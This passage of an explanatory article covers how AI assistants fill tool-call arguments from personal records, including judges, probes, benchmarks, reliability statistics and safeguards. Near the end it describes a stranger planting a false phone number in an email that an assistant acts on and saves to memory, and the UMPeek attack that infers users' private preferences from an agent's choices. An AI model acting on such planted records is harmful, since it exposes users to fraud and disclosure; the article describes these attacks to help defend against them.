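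A judge's source check can also accept wrong values. When the researchers added every passage of the history that contained the proposed value, the judges' scores also rose for wrong values. Three of the four judges then accepted between 28 and 49 of 59 wrong values that came from earlier steps. The largest, Qwen3.8-27B, accepted only 2. The number for the father's restaurant is this kind of value, because the passages would show that it is real.

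The paper's remedy, DeRef, has a separate model read the full history and work out the expected value without seeing the proposed one. The judge then gets both values and the source of the expected one. This raised the AUC of all four judges on all three tests, by 0.01 to 0.22, and brought it back to at least 0.98 when the source was hidden. A model that could see the proposed value endorsed the wrong value up to six times as often.

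DeRef still depends on the second model being right. When the researchers replaced the expected value with a wrong one, the judges' verdicts changed to match it on the two tests whose wrong values came from real models. If both models took Bob's "mom" to be his grandmother, the check would approve the mistake. Ma and colleagues recommend sending high-stakes calls to a person or to a check that doesn't rely on the judge.

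### A warning signal inside the model

Yu and colleagues, who built ParamBench, found a sign of trouble that appears before the model has written the value at all. At each layer, a language model turns the text so far into a *hidden state*, a long list of numbers that it uses to compute the next token. A *linear probe* is a simple formula that reads a single property from that list:

r = σ(w · h + b)

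Here *h* is the hidden state just before the model writes a value, and *r* is the predicted probability that the value will be right. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1.

To find the weights *w* and the constant *b*, the researchers ran the model on requests with known answers and labelled each value it wrote as right or wrong. They left the model unchanged. They trained a separate probe on each of a range of layers and kept the best one, which used a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

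The probe's AUC was 0.986, compared with 0.914 for the usual measure of confidence, the probability that the model gives to the tokens it writes. This means the probe ranked a wrong value above a right one in about 1.4% of pairs, compared with 8.6% for token probability.

Some of this accuracy may come from recognising which parameters are hard to fill. If a model nearly always gets the region right but often gets a nested filter wrong, a probe that only distinguished those two parameters would still rank many pairs correctly. Comparing correct and incorrect values for the same parameter would show how much more the probe detects.

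The assistant could search again or ask the user when the score is low. But the AUC only measures ranking, so a developer would have to check that the scores are calibrated before using *r* as the probability *p* in the rule for when to ask.

### Using the probe to train a model

Yu and colleagues used the probe to choose training data. Correct answers are expensive because an expert has to check every field, while user requests are plentiful. Their method has five steps:

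1. Fine-tune the model, meaning train it further, on a small set of requests with correct answers.
2. Train a probe for this model on the same set.
3. Have the model write several calls for each request that has no answer.
4. Keep the call with the highest average probe score, if that average passes a threshold, usually 0.9 or 0.95.
5. Fine-tune the original model on the correct answers plus the calls it kept.

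The average in step 4 can hide a bad value. If nine parameters score 0.99 and one scores 0.2, the average is 0.911, which passes a threshold of 0.9.

The paper's headline result is an increase in exact match from 19.7% to 59.6%, averaged over five open models and seven tests. Most of that came from ordinary fine-tuning:

| Training | Average exact match |
|---|---|
| None, only a prompt | 19.7% |
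| Correct answers only | 51.6% |
| Correct answers plus all the model's own calls | 53.9% |
| Correct answers plus calls chosen by majority vote | 48.9% |
| Correct answers plus calls chosen by token probability | 44.2% |
| Correct answers plus calls chosen by the probe | 59.6% |

Fine-tuning on correct answers accounts for 31.9 points of the 39.9-point gain, partly because it taught the models to produce the right format. The probe method adds the other 8.0. Adding the model's own calls without a filter gained 2.3 points, so choosing them with the probe accounts for about 5.7 of those 8.0 points. The probe method beat fine-tuning on correct answers alone in all 35 combinations of model and test.

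### Using the probe to choose between calls

The probe can also help after training, through *reranking*. The model writes up to 13 versions of a call, and the application uses the probe's scores to pick one or to combine the best-scoring values from several. Reranking added an average of 4.6 points on the two tests with the most deeply nested parameters. For Qwen3-8B, it added 4.4 points on ParamBench but at most 1.0 on each of the other six tests.

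Reranking often wouldn't help with Bob's call. The probe reads the hidden state before the value, so two versions with identical text up to that point get identical scores. `call_phone` has only one parameter, so the probe can't distinguish two phone numbers unless the model wrote different reasoning before each. In a call with many parameters, earlier values can differ, so the scores can differ too.

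With both methods, Qwen3-8B beat four frontier models on three of the seven tests, including BFCL, even though those models were given three examples. But Qwen3-8B had the advantage of training on data from the same tests. On ParamBench, which tested it on tools it hadn't trained on, it scored 33.1%, below all four frontier models with three examples.

The probe's AUC fell to 0.77 for Qwen3-8B and 0.71 for Llama-3.1-8B on a different dataset, so each new domain needs its own probe and its own correct answers. The researchers used 150 to 500 correct answers per test. The probe also needs access to the model's hidden states, which developers have with open models but not with models they reach through a commercial API.

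### Reasoning about each value

Any developer can change a tool's schema, however. Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Augmented Function Calling*, add a field called `think`, in which the model explains its choice before writing the arguments. Parameters that seem complex get a field of their own. For Bob's call, the result could be:

```json
{
  "phone_number": {
    "think": "Bob's mother is Alice. She prefers Rosa's on Mill Road, and the directory lists this number for it.",
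    "value": "+442079460123"
  }
}
```

The application removes the explanation before running the call. The model writes from left to right, so the explanation can affect the value only if it comes before it.

On ToolBench, a collection of more than 16,000 real APIs, the change raised the average share of completed tasks by 1.7 to 2.5 percentage points for seven models, all now old. GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the new arguments in 62% to 76% of comparisons and the old ones in 13% to 24%. The gain in completed tasks is the better guide to what users would notice. GPT-4o judged the arguments from the tool definitions, apparently without correct values to compare against, and Ma and colleagues found judges unreliable in that situation.

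The method scores each parameter on its data type, constraints and dependence on other parameters to determine which ones need their own explanation. A phone number is a plain string, so it would score low, even though resolving Bob's number takes four facts. A developer could instead require an explanation for any value the user didn't state.

### Learning rules from past failures

If an assistant keeps making the same mistake, a written rule may prevent it. *RIMRULE* (Gao, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to compare each failed run with the correct one and propose an if-then rule. It keeps only the rules that improve the result on the request that produced them.

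One failed request concerned the maternal grandfather of Viacheslav I of Kiev. The agent searched for that whole phrase and found no data. The resulting rule is to identify the mother first and then her father. Another rule applies directly to Bob's request. When a question is about an attribute of someone's relative, the agent should identify the relative before looking up the attribute.

The researchers then shorten the list of rules by minimising a cost:

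cost = α × (total length of the rules) − [k ln(k/n) + (n − k) ln(1 − k/n)]

The rules correct *k* of *n* past failures, and α sets how heavily length counts. The bracketed term is meant to penalise rules that correct fewer failures, but it is symmetric, so correcting 10 of 100 failures adds the same penalty (32.5) as correcting 90. The method avoids rules that correct few failures by starting from the full list, which already performs well, and making small changes.

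When the agent gets a new request, it receives only the rules that seem relevant. The results for a small model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, were:

| Test | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| ToolHop, questions with several steps | 26.5% | 31.1% |
| ToolHop, tools not seen in training | 35.1% | 43.1% |
| BFCL | 50.1% | 56.6% |
| BFCL, tools not seen in training | 45.0% | 48.5% |

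These scores cover many kinds of request, so they don't show how much the family rules helped. Rules learned from one model often helped another. Rules learned from Llama 3.2 raised o1-mini's score on ToolHop from 53.2% to 57.4%, although GPT-4o's fell from 58.1% to 57.4%.

Rules can also conflict. Under one published example, the agent should work out a maternal grandfather one relation at a time, while under another it should find a paternal grandfather directly with a genealogy tool. Because people can read the rules, a developer can spot and fix such conflicts. Obtaining the correct runs that the method learns from is harder, because a user who complains about reaching the wrong restaurant rarely explains which step went wrong.

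*Towards Robust Tool Use in Agents via Experience-Driven Adaptive Guidance* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents ExpG, a method that does not need correct runs. (This is a different team from those behind FamilyTool and MCP-Persona.) A judge answers ten yes-or-no questions about each past call, such as whether the arguments were in the right format. Another model then summarises what works and what goes wrong with each tool. The agent receives this guidance in its prompt, or in the tool's schema if one kind of failure dominates.

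Qwen3-8B's average success rate rose from 74.4% to 81.8% over three tests, one of which mainly measures the choice of tool. On API-Bank, which focuses on writing the call, the gain was 4.0 points. In the difficult parts of BFCL, where a parameter or a suitable tool may be missing, the gains were larger, at 13.1 points for single requests and 10.3 for longer conversations. The agent also took an average of 2.4 more steps in the difficult conversations and about one fewer in normal ones.

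A larger model, Qwen3-max, wrote that guidance. When Qwen3-8B wrote its own, the gains were roughly half as large, at 2.0 to 4.9 points depending on the test. ExpG sometimes failed because the judge identified the wrong cause or the agent changed its behavior too much in response to the guidance.

### When remembered tool sequences do harm

Some systems record which tools followed one another in past successes and use those sequences to suggest the next tool. The sequences contain no values, so they can lead an agent to a tool before it has the values to put in the call. *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (Hwang, Xuan and Kim, October 2026) compared two such systems, ToolNet and H-EPM, with using no memory, across nine open models and two tests. ToolNet did significantly worse than no memory in 12 of 18 comparisons. H-EPM did significantly better in only four,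 while using more than twice as many model calls.

In one case, a user asked for a reminder at 5 p.m. the next day without saying what it was for. H-EPM suggested the `add_reminder` tool, and the agent created a reminder with the text "Reminder" instead of asking. In another, set in September 2026, the user asked how long it was until Christmas. The agent searched for Christmas 2024 and answered 622 days, when the right answer was 108.

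These examples don't all show the same cause. The agent followed the suggestion in the reminder case, but in the Christmas case it made up the year while calling a tool that H-EPM hadn't suggested. The same model without the memory got the date right, so the extra suggestions may have distracted it.

The researchers examined 43 decisive moments in tasks where H-EPM had made one model, Mistral-Small, do worse. All but one of the suggestions were wrong, and the agent followed 18 of them.

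Even when the researchers always suggested the correct next tool to three models, 44 of the 138 failures they classified were errors in the arguments. Another 22 were needless calls, a category that includes making up values when the agent should have recognised that it couldn't complete the task.

Turning the same experience into short written lessons worked better. One lesson for the agent was to ask for missing details instead of using placeholder text, and another was to look up the current date before calculating with it. These lessons significantly improved results in nine of the 18 comparisons and significantly worsened them in one, with few extra model calls. But they barely changed the scores of the two stronger models tested, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, so a developer using a current frontier model would need to test the lessons before expecting similar gains.

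## Testing an assistant and deciding what it may do alone

The gains from probes, guidance and written lessons varied with the model and the test, so a developer can't tell from published results how often a particular assistant will make a mistake such as phoning the wrong restaurant. The developer has to measure it, and the results can help them decide which calls the assistant may make without asking the user first.

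### Building a test case

The easiest way to write a test is to start from a correct call and work backwards. Suppose the call dials Rosa's on Mill Road. The full request would be "Call Rosa's on Mill Road on +44 20 7946 0123." The developer removes the values a user would omit, which gives "Call the restaurant my mom likes", and puts the missing facts in the test user's records. For a test user named Bob, the records would include the link identifying Alice as his mom, her message about Rosa's, and the restaurant's directory entry.

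Each case then needs two checks. First, the model has to fail it without the personal data. The developer tests this by running the request several times with empty records. Mem2ActBench similarly discarded requests that a model could answer without the memories. A model is very unlikely to guess a phone number correctly, but it will often guess economy class, so for parameters with few options, the test needs some users for whom the unusual value is right.

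Second, the case needs one right answer. To check this, two people can separately read the request and the records and write down the tool call they would make. If they disagree, the records need another fact, or the case belongs with the ambiguous cases. If they agree on the restaurant but write its number in different formats, the scoring should accept both.

### Finding where the fault lies

The developer runs each case with no memory, with the assistant's normal retrieval, and in the oracle condition, with the right facts supplied. The pattern of results narrows down the cause:

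| No memory | Normal retrieval | Oracle condition | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | The request gives the answer away, or the model can guess it |
| Wrong | Right | Right | The assistant handles this case |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | The assistant didn't save the fact, or didn't find it |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The model can't use the facts it has, or the expected answer is wrong |
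| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The supplied facts leave out something that the search found |

If the assistant succeeds only in the oracle condition and the fact is in the memory store, the search is at fault.

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Memorizing Who, Knowing How*, made a comparison of this kind with PraxisMemBench. Its test set follows 20 invented users through 500 sessions in areas such as travel, shopping and health. Users state a fact or a way of doing something once, and later requests leave it out. A task might depend on both a user's latest meal preference and a routine she set up earlier for posting in Slack. The results for tasks that use tools were:

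| What the assistant has | Steps right | Whole tasks right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's own memory | 72% | 22% |
| Hermes' own memory | 75% | 26% |
| The long history in the prompt | 73% | 21% |
| Exactly the right memories (oracle) | 94% | 84% |

The oracle condition removed 79% of the shortfall that Claude Code's memory left, compared with a third in Mem2ActBench. This suggests that a model can complete most of these tasks once it has what it needs. But the oracle here supplied the right procedures as well as the facts. The model did no better with the long history in its prompt than with the memory systems, so it probably had trouble picking out the right facts even when it had them.

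Qin and colleagues also found that, as the history grew, problems with the links between memories, such as which routine applies to which situation, rose from 60% of failures in early sessions to 73% in late ones. A test that stops after a few sessions would miss some of this change.

A developer can test other parts of the process the same way, by supplying the correct directory result or the correct tool and seeing what still goes wrong. When Hwang and colleagues supplied the correct tool, choosing the wrong tool accounted for only 4% of the remaining failures.

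### When the right response isn't a call

If every case has an answer, an assistant that always guesses will look better than it is. Small changes to the records turn one case into several:

| Change to the records | Right response |
|---|---|
| None | Call Rosa's on Mill Road |
| Remove everything about Alice's taste in restaurants | Ask Bob, or explain what is missing |
| Add an equally recent message in which she praises the Golden Dragon | Ask which one he means |
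| Add a newer message saying that she has gone off Rosa's and now likes Luigi's | Call Luigi's |
| Give the wrong number on Rosa's contact card and the right one in the directory | Notice the conflict and check |

Scenarios with missing or false information need their own score. Of the 2,413 scenarios in Apple's ASTRA-bench, only 17 lack necessary information and 37 contain false information. An assistant that failed all 17 would lose less than one point from its average. Xiu and colleagues therefore reported these scenarios separately. False information lowered GPT-4.1's task completion by 23 points and Claude Opus 4.5's by 3, although 37 scenarios are too few for a precise comparison.

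An assistant that always asks would get a perfect score on the ambiguous cases, so it helps to pair each one with a clear version of the same request. The assistant gets credit only if it asks in the ambiguous case and makes the call in the clear one. Chen and colleagues scored their accepted and ignored suggestions in pairs for the same reason.

Scoring should also cover the assistant's other actions. In Xiu and colleagues' rule-based score, a forbidden side effect, such as deleting a calendar event the user wanted to keep, sets the whole scenario's score to zero. Without this rule, an assistant could call the right restaurant but also cancel Bob's dentist appointment, and still pass.

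### Repeating each case

A language model can write a different call each time it gets the same request. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) points out that an ordinary software test of an agent's output will therefore pass on some runs and fail on others.

If attempts are independent, an assistant that gets a request right 90% of the time will get it right five times in a row 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Researchers call the chance that all *k* attempts succeed *pass^k*, and the chance that at least one succeeds *pass@k*. Pass^k is the better measure for an assistant that makes phone calls, because a correct call doesn't undo earlier wrong ones.

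Two assistants that both average 90% on the same ten requests can also fail in very different ways. One might get each request right nine times in ten, while the other always gets nine of the requests right and always fails the tenth. The first has an average pass^5 of 59%, and the second 90%. Real assistants fall between these two.

Winata, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *T1-BENCH*, ran 12 models three times on each of 525 tasks. A model playing a customer searches for, books, changes or cancels things such as flights, hotels and kayaks, and the assistant has 76 tools. A run passes only if it includes every expected call with every expected argument and reproduces every expected result. Another model also rates the conversation from 1 to 5. Results for five of the models were:

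| | Passed at least once | Passed all three times | Helpfulness rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 61% | 41% | 4.95 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51% | 34% | 4.98 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 51% | 34% | 4.95 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37% | 21% | 4.81 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 37% | 9% | 3.39 |

GPT-5.4 and GPT-OSS-20B each completed about the same number of tasks at least once, but GPT-5.4 completed more than twice as many reliably. Gemma's lead may be partly due to the test set-up, since a Gemma model also played the customer.

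The tasks varied widely in difficulty. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 181 tasks in all three runs, failed 259 in all three and had mixed results on only 85. If every task had been equally hard, a model that passed 34% of them in all three runs would have passed about 97% at least once, but Claude passed only 51% at least once. GPT-6-astra's results were even more consistent in one group of tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of analytical work. It succeeded in all three attempts at every task that it completed at least once.

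This is useful to a developer, because a request that always fails has a cause they can look for. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks the same way, into those an agent always, sometimes or never completes. An assistant that sometimes fails may be more dangerous for Bob than one that always fails, because he will probably stop checking after three correct calls to Rosa's.

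To estimate pass^k, developers usually run a case *n* times, count the successes *c*, and compute:

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*, so the formula gives the share of those choices that contain no failure. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeded in 8 of 10 runs. Only one of the 45 ways to choose 8 of those runs contains no failure, so pass^8 is 2.2%. Yet an agent with a true success rate of 80% would succeed 8 times in a row about 17% of the time (0.8⁸).

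Both calculations are correct. The formula is right on average over many tests, but a single test of ten runs can give an estimate far from the true value. Nine successes would have given 20%, and ten would have given 100%. A developer who wants to estimate the chance of eight successes in a row therefore needs many more than ten runs.

Comparing repeated runs of a test case doesn't reveal a value that is wrong every time, such as when an assistant phones Luigi's by mistake on every run. *Skill Roulette* (2026) cites a study by Yagubyan of six models on 19 tasks, which found no significant link between writing the same arguments on each run and getting the task right.

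### How many successes are enough?

An assistant that makes no errors in 300 trials could still have an error rate of about 1%. If the true rate is *r* and the trials are independent, the chance of no errors is (1 − r)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *r* is about 1%, so a higher rate would be hard to reconcile with the result. In general, after *n* trials without an error, the rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

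The trials have to be independent, and repeated runs of the same request often aren't. If a developer gets 300 successes by running 30 requests ten times each, and each request either always works or always fails, the test amounts to only 30 trials. The error rate on other requests could then be as high as 10%. A better test uses many different requests and repeats each a few times to find the unreliable ones.

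Even a low error rate can produce many mistakes in a popular product. Apple says that people make more than 2.5 billion requests to Siri every day, according to PhoneArena. If one request in a thousand required Siri to fill in a value the user hadn't stated, and 1% of those values were wrong, Siri would make more than 25,000 such mistakes a day.

Developers also need to rerun the test when they change the model, the memory system or a tool's schema. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* compares versions with a McNemar test, which uses only the cases whose result changed. This is better than comparing the two averages, because most cases will give the same result both times. Suppose a new version reliably completes 12 cases that the old one didn't, and no longer reliably completes 4 that the old one did. If the new version were no better or worse, a split at least this uneven would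 turn up about 8% of the time, so the developer should run more cases before concluding that it is better.

### What invented users leave out

Personal records are private, so nearly all of these tests use invented people. A language model usually writes their messages, and the records tend to be tidier than real ones. Xiu and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic records can't fully reproduce the noise and oddities of real data. A real phone may hold three contact cards for the same person and ten years of messages in which the whole family calls a restaurant by its former name.

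Simulated users are also more cooperative than real ones. Those in T1-Bench have simple personalities, pursue a fixed goal, and ask only for things the tools can provide. Real users change their minds halfway through, ask for things that don't exist, and give replies that don't answer the question. All the places in T1-Bench are in the United States.

T1-Bench is more realistic than most tests in letting tasks continue across sessions. A memory module keeps the conversation and short summaries of earlier tool results, so the benchmark can test whether an assistant picks up where it stopped when the customer returns. It doesn't test whether the assistant can find one sentence about a new address among years of chat. No model completed any of the largest tasks, which combine 8 or 11 kinds of service, even once. But there were only five tasks of each size and the pass rule was strict, so we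 can infer little about how close the models came.

After testing on invented users, a developer can run a trial with volunteers in which the assistant writes tool calls but doesn't make them. The volunteers make the calls themselves in the usual way, and software compares their calls with the assistant's. If the comparison runs on the volunteer's phone, only the result has to leave the phone. The trial shows which values real users leave out and how messy their records are. It also gives better evidence than asking volunteers to approve the assistant's calls, because people tend to accept wrong values when they haven't worked out the right ones themselves.

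### Mistakes that nobody notices

If the assistant calls the wrong branch of the restaurant, the phone tool still returns a success result and the person who answers still takes the booking. The assistant then tells Bob that his table is ready. Bob doesn't find out about the mistake until the evening of the meal, when his mother is waiting at the other branch.

Complaints and satisfaction ratings are therefore poor measures of accuracy. In T1-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6's conversations averaged 4.98 out of 5 for helpfulness, though it passed only a third of tasks on all three attempts. Part of this gap comes from the strict pass rule, which can fail a model for solving a task in a way the researchers didn't list. But a conversation can also be polite, clear and helpful while the booking has the wrong date. The judge gave these high ratings even though it saw the tool calls, and its ratings agreed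 only moderately with those of human reviewers.

Four kinds of mistake are especially likely to go unnoticed:

| Mistake | Why nobody may notice | What helps most |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recipient: a message for one Sam goes to another | The message arrives, and the other Sam may not reply | A preview with the full name and number, and a short delay before sending |
| Wrong account: a payment comes out of the joint account | The payment succeeds | Confirmation that names the account, the amount and the payee |
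| Wrong date: "next Friday" becomes this Friday | The confirmation email looks normal | A preview with the weekday and date, and a booking that the user can cancel |
| Disclosure: a message to a restaurant mentions a guest's illness | The restaurant has no reason to object | Leaving out whatever the task doesn't need, and a preview of the exact text |

A preview helps only if it shows the value the assistant worked out. If the assistant asks "Call your mom's favourite restaurant?", it is repeating Bob's own words, and he will say yes whichever number is in the call. If it asks "Call Rosa's on Mill Road?", he can object if that is the wrong restaurant. Adding the source, such as "from Alice's message in November", helps him judge how much to trust the value.

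Undo works for actions that can be delayed or reversed. An email program can hold a message for ten seconds, and a calendar can restore a deleted event. But once a phone call has been made or someone has read about a guest's illness, undo can't help. It also depends on the user noticing the mistake in time, so it works best with a preview.

Confirmation keeps the assistant from making a call until the user agrees, which makes it the strongest of these safeguards and the most tiresome. If the assistant asks for it before every call, users will start agreeing without reading. It is best kept for calls that cost money, reach other people or can't be reversed.

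Test results can help set that line. After 300 independent trials without a failure, the error rate could still be about 1%, so by the rule for when to ask, the assistant should act alone only where a mistake would be less bad for the user than answering 100 questions. The non-refundable booking, which was as bad as 60 questions, would qualify. If sending money to the wrong person is as bad as 500 questions, the developer would need 1,500 payment trials without a failure. Few developers will run that many realistic trials, so payments should normally require confirmation.

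This calculation sets a policy for a type of call, but the assistant should still ask about an individual call if the evidence for it is weak, as when the directory lists two branches of Rosa's.

A memory that the user can see and edit lets the user fix the cause of a wrong value. If Bob changes Luigi's to Rosa's in a preview, that call will be right, but the assistant may suggest Luigi's again next month unless the correction also reaches the saved record and any summary the assistant wrote from it. Each record should also show its date, so that Bob can tell an old preference from a mistaken one.

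### What companies have shipped

Apple made the most public attempt at this problem in 2024, when it announced a version of Siri with "personal context", which, according to Gizmodo, would find information from across a user's apps. Apple then postponed it to 2026 and, according to Thurrott's *What If Siri … Just Worked?*, settled a class-action lawsuit over its marketing of features that never arrived.

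According to Axios' *Apple's Siri AI is both cool and 2 years too late* (2026), Apple announced the replacement, Siri AI, in June 2026 and built it through a partnership with Google. Apple's press release (2026) gives the example of finding a restaurant that a friend recommended in a message. Cult of Mac reproduces one of Apple's sample requests, "Play the podcast that my wife sent me the other day". It has the same structure as Bob's request, since Siri has to identify the wife, find her message, and take the podcast from it.

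Apple released Siri AI on 14 September and added more languages on 26 October. iClarified's *Apple Launches Siri AI Beta With Personal Context* (2026) reports that the September release was a beta. When Apple announced Siri AI, it said the assistant would not be available at first on iPhones and iPads in the European Union, or on any device in China.

Early users describe Siri AI mostly as good at finding facts:

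- Pixel Envy's *Siri Takes on Siri, Now Old Enough to Drive* repeated a request from 2018 for a romantic Italian restaurant "near my office". The old Siri always had trouble with the office, and a preview of the new one handled it without difficulty.
- Persaud (2026), in *4 Of The Biggest Problems I Have With Siri AI*, asked about an airport transfer while looking at a holiday booking. Siri found a message in a group chat in which a friend had confirmed that the transfer was free.
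- 9to5Mac's *Here's how the first week with Siri AI went for Joanna Stern* describes a request for souvenirs for Stern's children, based on what Siri knew about them. Stern called the answer "pretty dead-on", and when she asked how it knew, Siri said it had used her messages.
- podfeet (2026), in *Siri Successes and Failures*, phoned a hotel to change a reservation. While the phone was still ringing, the screen showed the confirmation number and said that it came from Mail.

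The hotel call is a good example of a preview. The phone found a value the caller would need, showed where it came from, and let her decide whether to use it.

Persaud complained that Siri sometimes went silent or answered on the wrong device, and podfeet complained that it sometimes refused to send a Telegram message or took ten seconds to open the garage. None of these accounts establishes that Siri made a call with a wrong argument. That is weak evidence that such errors are rare, because the reviewers each tried only a few requests, mostly asked questions whose answers they could check, and might not have noticed a silent mistake.

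Apple has also shipped a form of preference inference. When Siri drafts an email, it can copy the way the user normally writes to the recipient, for example by using short bullet points for a manager. This is a sensible place to start because the user sees the draft before it is sent.

According to techyes, Google's Gemini gets personal facts directly from a user's email or calendar if the user has opted in to sharing them. Siri instead searches an index on the device, and sends only the relevant personal data to Apple's servers when the device can't handle a request alone.

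Under either arrangement, a fact stored somewhere the assistant can't search looks the same as a fact that doesn't exist. Siri can search apps from other companies only if their developers have connected them to Apple's index. If Alice recommended Rosa's in an app that isn't connected, and Luigi's in an older text message, Siri could find only Luigi's. An assistant should therefore mention which apps it searched, at least before it acts on the result.

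Less evidence is available on Amazon's Alexa+. When Apple announced its delay, Amazon had presented the upgraded Alexa but not yet released it. CNBC, quoted on a Wisconsin School of Business page, reported at the time that all consumer voice assistants had had trouble with incorrect answers and automating tasks. This is too broad to show whether wrong tool-call arguments were the cause, and it predates the current products.

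### Records that other people can write to

So far, the wrong values have come from honest mistakes. But other people can add to many of the records an assistant relies on. Anyone who knows Bob's email address can email him that Rosa's has a new phone number. If the assistant acts on the message, it will call whatever number the sender chose.

A source check won't stop this, because the number does appear in a real email in Bob's inbox. The assistant also has to consider who could have put it there:

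| Record | Who can write to it |
|---|---|
| A contact card that Bob typed in | Bob |
| A shared family calendar | Anyone in the family |
| Emails, texts and calendar invitations | Anyone who has his address or number |
| A business directory | The business, and perhaps the public |
| The assistant's own memory | The assistant, using any of the above |

The last row deserves the most care. If the assistant saves "Rosa's new number is…" as a fact about the restaurant, the record may no longer show that it came from a stranger's email. Deleting the email won't remove the saved number, and months later it will look like something Bob said. The assistant should therefore record the original source with each fact it saves, and trust the fact no more than that source.

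How much the source of a value matters depends on the call. An email from a stranger is enough evidence for the title of a film that Bob wants to look up. For a payment, a password reset or a message with private details, the recipient should come from a record that only Bob can change, or Bob should confirm it. If a new message contradicts a contact card that he typed in, the assistant should show him both values and their sources. Always using the newest value helps when preferences change, but here it would let any recent message replace the number on the card.

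### What an assistant's choices reveal

Personal facts can also leak through the calls, even if nobody else can read the assistant's memory. Suppose a colleague's assistant asks Omar's to suggest a restaurant for a meeting, without mentioning food, and Omar's assistant suggests a vegetarian one. That could be chance, but if it also picks vegetarian catering for a workshop, the colleague can be fairly confident that Omar doesn't eat meat.

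Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, tested how much an attacker can infer about a user from how a personalized assistant behaves. The attacker is someone the assistant is supposed to deal with, such as a collaborator or a service provider. They make only ordinary requests, never ask about the user, and see only the assistant's replies and visible actions. The attack method, UMPeek, finds what the assistant chose when a request left a choice open, then uses different tasks to test possible explanations for that choice.

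By the researchers' measure, UMPeek recovered more than six times as much as the best of seven existing attacks, partly because those attacks try to extract stored text, which these systems don't expose. UMPeek also worked on three commercial-style memory services and on OpenClaw, a personal agent. The ratio doesn't show how much of a typical person's profile would leak, but the researchers count even one correct inference as a leak, which is reasonable when the inference concerns someone's health or religion.

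Shortening an assistant's memory reduces leaks but doesn't prevent them. Li and colleagues cite a test in which replacing conversations with summaries of key facts cut the extraction of planted secret text by 64% to 76%, with almost no loss of personalisation. But a summary such as "vegetarian" still affects every restaurant the assistant picks. Defences that examined each reply separately left much of the information recoverable. Stronger defences that tracked the whole exchange reduced the leak but made the assistant less useful, because the attacker learns from the same choices that help the user.

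A developer can reduce the exposure by limiting which preferences affect which calls. Omar's assistant can use everything it knows when it shows him a list of flights, since only he sees which ones it left out. When it deals with an outside party, it could use only the preferences the task requires and ask Omar before a sensitive one affects the result. He may be happy for a caterer to know he is vegetarian but not for an airline to know he always looks for the cheapest fare.
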